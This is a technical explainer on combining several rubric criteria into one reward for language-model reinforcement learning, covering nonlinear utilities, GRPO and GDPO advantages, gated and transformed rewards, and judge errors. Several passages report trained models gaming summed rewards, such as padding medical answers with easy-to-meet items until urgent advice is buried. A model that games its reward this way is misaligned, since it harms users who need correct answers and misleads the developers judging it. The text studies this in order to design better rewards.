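The larger state space is the most obvious drawback of a nonlinear utility, but the utility can make learning harder even when the state space is small. If the utility is the smaller of the two districts' totals, a taxi receives no reward for its first passenger because the other district's total is still 0. It receives a point only when it serves the other district, although both trips were necessary. Rewarding the change in utility at each step is still better than giving the whole utility as a reward at the end, but it doesn't solve this problem. A utility such as $\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}$ rewards the first trip too, though it favors balance less strongly.

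Nonlinear utilities also complicate reward shaping. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that shaping may no longer be safe when a nonlinear utility is applied to rewards that already include the shaping. Suppose potential-based shaping subtracts 3 from the first total on every run. This changes no rankings under a weighted sum. But if the utility is the smaller of the two totals, $(4,4)$ beats $(6,2)$ by 4 to 2 before the subtraction, and afterwards the totals are $(1,4)$ and $(3,2)$, so the second run wins by 2 to 1. The paper suggests treating the shaping as a separate objective. The designer can also calculate the change in utility first and then add the shaping, so that it doesn't affect the totals.

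A nonlinear utility also requires the designer to find more numbers. A linear reward with eight attributes has seven ratios between weights. Giving each attribute a curve made of four straight pieces raises this to 31. Adding a term for each of the 28 pairs of attributes makes 59, and a formula with a term for every combination of attributes has 254. To determine them, people would have to answer many more questions, including questions about gambles, which they find difficult. The designer can avoid most of this work by curving one attribute or adding one interaction where a test has shown a clear preference.

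In some nonlinear formulas without explicit weights, the units act as weights. For example, if the utility is the smaller of "minutes saved" and "hard brakes avoided", measuring time in seconds instead can change which one is smaller. Smith and colleagues say some relative scale between objectives is unavoidable, and they list how to set it as an open problem in the field.

A nonlinear reward is harder to read because the exchange rate between two attributes changes from trip to trip. A designer can publish the rates for a few typical trips beside the formula so that others can still criticize the reward.

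## Weighted criteria in language-model training

Language-model developers often score an answer on several criteria, such as accuracy, safety and clarity, and train the model to earn a higher combined score. They also have to choose whether to combine the scores with a weighted sum or a nonlinear formula. Here the state is the prompt and the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a trajectory is a complete answer. The scorer usually judges the answer once, when it is finished, so each criterion's score is an attribute total.

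### From criteria to a policy update

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions in medicine and science that a program can't easily mark. For each question, their pipeline works as follows:

1. A stronger language model reads a reference answer and writes a rubric, a list of criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
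2. The model in training writes 16 answers.
3. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. The program combines the judge's decisions into one reward per answer.
5. A learning algorithm makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

In one version, step 4 is a weighted sum,

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_jc_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. The weights are 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

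Step 5 uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer only with the others in its group. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one, with a limit on how far one update can go.

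One of the medical questions shows that the sum can give a dangerous answer a higher reward than a safer one, even when the judge makes no mistake. A patient's blood is dangerously acidic, and a full correction would take 780 units of sodium bicarbonate. The reference answer recommends about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting too fast is risky. Suppose one answer applies the right formula, uses the patient's data, interprets the test result and mentions the risk, but recommends all 780 units. It earns $1+0.7+0.3+0.9=2.9$ of the 5.3 available points. A short answer that recommends 150 units, explains why and mentions the risk earns $1+0.7+0.9=2.6$.

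In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher than one trained on ratings without a rubric. But HealthBench also adds up points for separate criteria, so a model can score well on it by meeting easy criteria.

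### Correctness and format

Suppose a model writes four answers, and the judge gives each a 0 or 1 for correctness and a 0 or 1 for format. The table shows the advantages under five reward formulas:

| Answer (correctness, format) | Sum | Correctness counts double | Format counts only if correct | Product | Correctness alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (1,0) | 0 | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.50 | 0.87 |
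| (0,1) | 0 | −0.39 | −0.78 | −0.50 | −0.87 |
| (1,1) | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.31 | 1.50 | 0.87 |
| (0,0) | −1.22 | −1.16 | −0.78 | −0.50 | −0.87 |

Adding the scores gives rewards of 1, 1, 2 and 0. The first two rewards equal the average, so the algorithm learns nothing from those answers, although only one is correct. The weights cause this tie, and doubling the weight on correctness breaks it. Multiplying the scores gives a correct answer in the wrong format the same reward as a wrong answer. That may be right if another program has to read the output, but a person would usually prefer the correct answer.

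Normalising the summed rewards causes a separate problem. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider groups of two answers. If the sums are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the sums are 0 and 2, so an answer that meets both criteria gets no larger advantage than an answer that meets one. Their method, GDPO, normalises each criterion separately and then adds the results, which changes the advantages for 0 and 2 to −1.41 and 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages over the whole training batch.

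GDPO does not break the tie in the table, because the correct, badly formatted answer gets an advantage of $0.87-0.87=0$ and the incorrect, well-formatted answer also gets 0. Liu and colleagues also claim nonzero advantages for three answers that score 1, 1, 0 on one criterion and 0, 0, 1 on the other. The advantages for each criterion are nonzero, but they cancel when added with equal weights.

GDPO can separate such answers when the scores on one criterion vary less than those on the other. In the group (1,0), (0,1), (0,1), (0,0), the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.63 and the well-formatted wrong ones get 0.37. Correctness has more weight in this group because GDPO divides each criterion's scores by their standard deviation, which is smaller for correctness. If the correctness and format scores were swapped, the well-formatted wrong answer would get a higher advantage than the correct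 ones.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. For a model called DeepSeek-R1-7B, the results on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, were:

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
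| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When the reward was a sum, both algorithms made answers shorter but somewhat less accurate. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. Only GDPO with the conditional length reward improved on the original model's accuracy. The four trained versions differed less on the other four benchmarks.

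Dropping the division by the standard deviation from GRPO also keeps more of the differences between rewards, but it failed in a test of calling software tools. A small model trained this way never produced the correct format in the final evaluation, whereas it did so 76% of the time when trained with ordinary GRPO and 81% with GDPO.

### Grouping criteria instead of adding them

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether the sum itself makes medical answers worse. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several rewards and measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage is the HealthBench score, which adds up criteria specific to each conversation. Doctors wrote separate criteria for appropriateness, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, and these were not used in training. A language model judged both measures.

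| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the sum of the weighted criteria raised coverage and halved appropriateness. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as the right decision about urgency, and it is far easier to produce.

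In the grouped version, the answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the criteria succeed independently with probabilities $p_j$, the expected gain from improving criterion $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial E[r]}{\partial p_i}=W_k\prod_{j\ne i}p_j$$

where $W_k$ is the group's share of the total weight and the product covers the other criteria in the group. If two others succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, improving the third earns a tenth of what it would if they always succeeded. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

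The experiment is good evidence against adding up separately scored criteria in this setting, but it doesn't support strict all-or-nothing rules, since a version of ProRubric with partial credit reached 36.3 and the overall rating did about as well. Every reward in the table left appropriateness well below the original model's, while teaching the model to imitate example answers raised it to 66.3.

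The effect also depended on the subject. Training on the sum lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it by 16 points in writing. Two judges who compared the answers without a rubric both preferred the original model in medicine and the trained one in writing. They disagreed in science, where one preferred the original model in 90% of comparisons and the other in 1%.

Other designs apply a gate to the sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *RUBAS* (2026) penalizes a violation of a strict criterion only on that criterion's dimension. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of dependencies between criteria to adjust their scores before combining them.

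If every answer in a GRPO group fails the gate, they all get the same reward and an advantage of 0. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore recommends rewards that keep partial credit and vary whenever answers differ in quality. When the ProRubric researchers merged all criteria into one set, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the GRPO groups.

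A sum also tolerates judging errors better. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that independent errors partly average out across criteria. With an all-or-nothing rule, one error is enough to reject an answer. If the judge wrongly rejects each of ten satisfied criteria 5% of the time, a perfect answer passes only $0.95^{10}\approx60\%$ of the time.

### Transforming scores before adding them

A gentler alternative is to transform each score nonlinearly so that a very good result on one criterion can't make up for a poor one on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) does this for helpfulness and harmlessness, using a separate reward model for each. A reward model is a neural network that predicts how people would compare answers.

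They call an answer good on property $i$ if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The probability of this comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, a sigmoid function $\sigma$ of the difference between two scores:

$$p_i=\sigma(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ are the scores of the answer and the reference. If the judgments on different properties are independent for a given answer, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of the $p_i$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

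$$u=\log\prod_i p_i=\sum_i\log\sigma(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}})$$

Their example compares two answers:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of being good on property A | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Probability of being good on property B | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sum of raw scores, relative to the references | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Probability of being good on both | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sum of transformed scores | −0.21 | −0.81 |

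The raw scores tie because the second answer's excellent result on B cancels its poor result on A. The transformed score flattens out above the reference, so improving a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the raw score but only 0.009 to the transformed one. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) has a similar aim. It criticizes linear sums because they can hide one critically low score and because they keep rewarding improvements to already satisfactory scores.

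Wang and colleagues compared their method with the best of nine weighted sums. They counted an answer as a success only if it beat the original model's median on both properties. The transformed sum succeeded more often, both in reinforcement learning and when a program picked the best of several answers. For single properties, the transformation also reduced shortcuts such as formatting everything as a list or telling the user to consult a professional. Using zero as the reference level for every prompt gave worse results than no transformation.

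The transform doesn't help with criteria scored only 0 or 1. Each criterion then has just two possible transformed values, and if both criteria use the same transform, (1,0) and (0,1) still have the same sum.

The transformed sum is also still an additive utility, so its average doesn't reflect how often an answer is good on both properties. Suppose half of one model's answers have a 0.9 chance of being good on each property, and the other half have a 0.1 chance on each. Another model's answers all have a 0.9 chance on one property and a 0.1 chance on the other, and each property has the higher chance in half of them. The two models have the same average transformed score, but if the chances are independent within each answer, 41% of the first model's answers are good on both properties, compared with 9% of the second's.

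Wang and colleagues' training objective also includes a penalty for departing from the original model. At one setting of that penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times its chance of being good on both properties. The link to "all criteria met" therefore depends on the penalty as well as the transform.

### Rewarding a checked result

When a program can check the answer, developers can reward correctness alone, for example by giving 1 point if a mathematical answer matches the known solution or if software passes its tests. Gunjal and colleagues describe this as a rubric with a single criterion. Good formatting then cannot compensate for a wrong answer. A fixed rule also replaces the judge's opinion, although the rule can be faulty too. Software may pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tested.

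The last column of the correctness and format table shows that this reward separates right from wrong answers as far as possible but ties the two correct ones, although one is in the wrong format. This measurement tie extends to anything the check doesn't record, such as the clarity of an explanation, the time a person needs to read it or how easy the code is to maintain. The DeepSeek model answered more than half of the AIME problems correctly before the extra training, but 86% of its answers were over the length limit. If every answer in a group is correct, they all have an advantage of 0, so GRPO provides no training signal about their other qualities.

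According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, a reward for the final answer also ignores the quality of the reasoning. The survey describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical arguments even when the final answer is right. It also reports that combining checked rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone. When a task has both a checkable result and softer qualities, a developer can count the softer qualities only for answers that pass the check, as Liu and colleagues did with length.

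### Faults of the scorers

A better formula won't help if the judge scores answers wrongly on the criteria. To check the judge, a developer can ask an expert to mark a few badly ranked answers on every criterion and put those marks into the same formula. If the ranking is now right, the judge was the problem. If it is still wrong, as in the bicarbonate example, the problem is the formula or the list of criteria. If people clearly prefer one of two answers that have the same correct marks on every criterion, a criterion is missing. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) treats the true reward as a function of hidden criteria and argues that developers should try to find all of them.

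A common judging error, which *MetaRubric* (2026) calls vacuous credit, is to accept a vague statement as if it gave the required information. For example, a judge might accept "correct the acidity cautiously" as a recommendation of 150 units. The vague answer then receives as much credit as the specific one, and GRPO may reinforce it.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found that criteria with equal weights can affect the ranking of answers unequally. Many judges return a degree of confidence instead of 0 or 1. The gap between the average scores of answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't, which they call the reward gain, differs between criteria. Suppose the gain is 20 for one criterion and 5 for each of two others. With equal weights, an answer that meets only the first criterion scores on average 10 points higher than one that meets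 only the other two.

Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the rankings less accurate. With a small judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random errors in that criterion's scores. They did better by clipping, which replaces scores outside a range with the nearest endpoint. The endpoints are the medians of the low and high clusters of scores in the current group of answers.

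| Treatment of the scores | Groups ranked correctly, small judge | Groups ranked correctly, larger judge | Writing score after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw | 75.3% | 84.9% | 45.8 |
| Converted to 0 or 1 | 31.4% | 62.8% | Not tested |
| Converted to a probability | 74.6% | 85.1% | 48.5 |
| Clipped | 77.2% | 85.4% | 52.2 |

The writing scores come from a separate benchmark, on which the untrained model scored 43.3. Replacing the judge improved ranking much more than changing how its scores were treated. In training, with the judge fixed, clipping made a large difference. Converting scores to 0 or 1 did badly largely because it produced many ties.

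These rankings can't show whether summing criteria is right, because Fan and colleagues define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria. By that standard, a correct answer in the wrong format is as good as a wrong answer in the right format.

GDPO's separate normalisation can also magnify errors, since it divides by a small number when the answers hardly differ on a criterion. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) also normalises each criterion separately, but ignores criteria whose reliability is below 0.8 or whose standard deviation is at most 5% of the possible range.

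### Rewriting one attribute of an answer

A reward model that gives one overall score has no list of weights to inspect. A developer can still test its response to an attribute by changing that attribute in many answers and comparing the scores. Comparing long answers with short ones doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long ones may also be more accurate.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, ask a language model to rewrite each answer with one attribute changed and everything else the same. The rewriter tends to make other changes too, such as correcting spelling. They therefore rewrite the new version back again and compare the two rewrites, which should both have the corrected spelling. For an answer $y$ that starts with the attribute, the estimated effect is

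$$\delta=R(y_{\text{removed, restored}})-R(y_{\text{removed}})$$

In a test of the method, spelling mistakes were added to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewritten to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, which would suggest that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Rewritten again to begin with a vowel, it still scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is 0 and the spelling mistakes explain the difference. Across all the reviews, the double rewrite gave an effect near zero however many mistakes were added, while a single rewrite made the vowel appear to lower the score more as mistakes increased.

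For leading reward models, the method gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than simple comparisons did. One of these models was designed to correct another's bias towards long answers. By the new estimate, it improved less than it had seemed to and may have started to penalise complexity.

The method assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score adds to the attribute's effect. An average effect can also hide an interaction, so a developer could estimate the effect of format separately for correct and incorrect answers, provided that rewriting the format leaves correctness unchanged. If good format raises the scores of wrong answers as much as those of right ones, the reward model is adding the two qualities together.

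Reber and colleagues leave open how a reward model's response to an attribute affects the model trained on it. The edit test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides some evidence for medical answers. Before training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the average change in three rewards:

| Edit | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing groups | ProRubric |
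|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |

Paraphrasing an answer changed each reward by about 1 point, so smaller changes may be noise. Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its key advice, name one more item and score about 6 points higher. This fits the training results, where the model wrote answers four times as long and often made the main decision hard to find. The sum did not penalize the needless test because no criterion forbade it. ProRubric's failure clauses added that penalty.
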